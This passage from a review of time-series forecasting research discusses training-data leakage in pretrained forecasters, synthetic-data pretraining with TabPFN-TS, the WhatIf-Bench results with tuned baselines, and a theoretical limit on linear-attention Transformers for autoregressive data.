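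Up to 1 May 2020, the model trained with the later data had an average error of about 190 index points, 12% lower than the other model's 217, and it did better in eight of ten runs with different seeds. After that date their errors were nearly equal, at 108.3 and 108.7. The extra stock data made up less than 1% of the training values. Meyer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, where nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro ridership that the model had to forecast. In that experiment, training data that overlapped the test period cut the error by 43%.

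Both experiments used conditions in which leakage was likely, and Meyer and colleagues say that its size in real pretrained models is unknown. However, a 12% bias would be about as large as t0-alpha's apparent lead over PatchTST. It would help only the pretrained models, because a linear model fitted to the past of a single series cannot learn from the future of related series. GIFT-Eval flags models whose pretraining included its test data and offers a pretraining collection without that data, but neither measure prevents leakage through related series from the same period. Meyer and colleagues therefore propose testing only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison.

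Pretraining only on artificial data keeps the test series out of the training data. TabPFN is a Transformer trained on hundreds of millions of computer-generated tables, and TabPFN-TS applies it to time series by turning each time step into a table row. TS-Arena, a site that ranks forecasting models, describes it as competitive with models many times its size. The clearest comparison with simple methods is on a different task, filling gaps in a series. *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error over 33 datasets of 0.293 for TabPFN-TS, 0.386 for the best model trained on each dataset and 0.506 for straight lines drawn across the gaps. Pretraining can therefore bring a real gain without access to the test series, at least on that task.

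### A benchmark that tuned its simple baselines

*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use known outside influences, such as a planned change of speed limit in a traffic forecast. Its 37,665 tasks combine series from simulators of data centers, power grids, roads and water networks with exact rules for how each influence changes the series. In half of the tasks, the influences repeat values the model has already seen, and in the other half they move outside that range. The skill score is the reduction in error compared with repeating the last value, so 50% means half the error of that baseline.

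The simple baselines were linear regression, ridge regression (which penalizes large weights) and the decision-tree method XGBoost. In the main results, each predicts a step only from the influences at that step and ignores the recent values of the series itself. To find out whether this weakness drove their conclusions, Ashok and colleagues tried 34 variants with extra inputs, mainly recent values. The best variants raised the skill scores by 7 to 9 points:

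| Skill score (%) | Whole range of outcomes | Point forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high reasoning effort | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| t0-gamma | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| TimesFM-3 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| Timestral | 59.2 | 52.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 50.8 | 42.0 |
| TiRex-2 | 46.7 | 36.5 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| XGBoost, untuned | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Linear regression, tuned | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Linear regression, untuned | 26.2 | 26.2 |

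(The regression models and Claude give only point forecasts, so their two scores are the same.)

Ashok and colleagues picked the variants by test score, which favors the baselines, and the leading models still won. They conclude that tuning changes none of their findings. That is true of the main finding, that every model does much worse when the influences leave the familiar range. Tuned XGBoost falls from 72.2% to 15.8% outside that range and stays behind every pretrained model.

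The ranking on all tasks is less certain. Tuned XGBoost overtakes Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, and on point forecasts it comes within 1.1 points of Timestral and 2.9 of TimesFM-3. Ashok and colleagues did not tune its tree depth or learning rate, so further tuning might close those gaps.

General-purpose language models, which read the numbers as text, scored best. This does not contradict the findings of Tan and colleagues, who tested language models as fixed components inside forecasters, on data without known future influences. Claude took about 270 seconds per series, while t0-gamma took 0.04 seconds.

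### A theoretical limit and its assumptions

In *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified Transformer cannot beat a linear model on one kind of data. In an autoregressive process of order p, each value is a fixed weighted sum of the previous p values plus random noise:

x(t+1) = ρ₁ · x(t) + … + ρ_p · x(t−p+1) + ε

They assume the process is stable, meaning that the effect of each shock dies out. Their Transformer consists only of attention layers, without softmax or the small nonlinear networks between layers. It reads the history as overlapping windows of p + 1 values and predicts one step ahead.

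No method can have an expected squared error below the variance of the noise, σ², and the best linear model reaches it. For a single attention layer with the best possible weights, the proof gives

error ≥ σ² + ρᵀ Δ ρ

where ρ is the list of coefficients and Δ is a matrix that makes the last term positive for any finite history. With normally distributed noise, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of past values n grows. More layers can reduce the error but never take it below that of the linear model.

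In iterated forecasting, the attention model's predictions shrink exponentially toward the average, as the ideal forecast of a stable process also does. For example, if each value is on average 0.8 times the last and the current value is 2, the ideal forecast is 1.6 one step ahead and about 0.02 after 20 steps. But the attention model's error exceeds the linear model's at every horizon.

The proof is little help in predicting which trained model will win on real data. On a linear process, no model can beat the right linear formula. The comparison also assumes the linear model already has the best coefficients, whereas a regression fitted to n past values has an estimation error that itself shrinks roughly as 1/n. Chronos, PatchTST and their successors have the softmax and nonlinear networks that the proof leaves out, and real series need not follow a linear rule. PatchTST's lead of about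 5% over an exactly fitted linear model on Traffic suggests that at least that dataset does not. The theorem is more consistent with the results on ETTh1, where a linear model with 900 weights had already captured most of what could be predicted.
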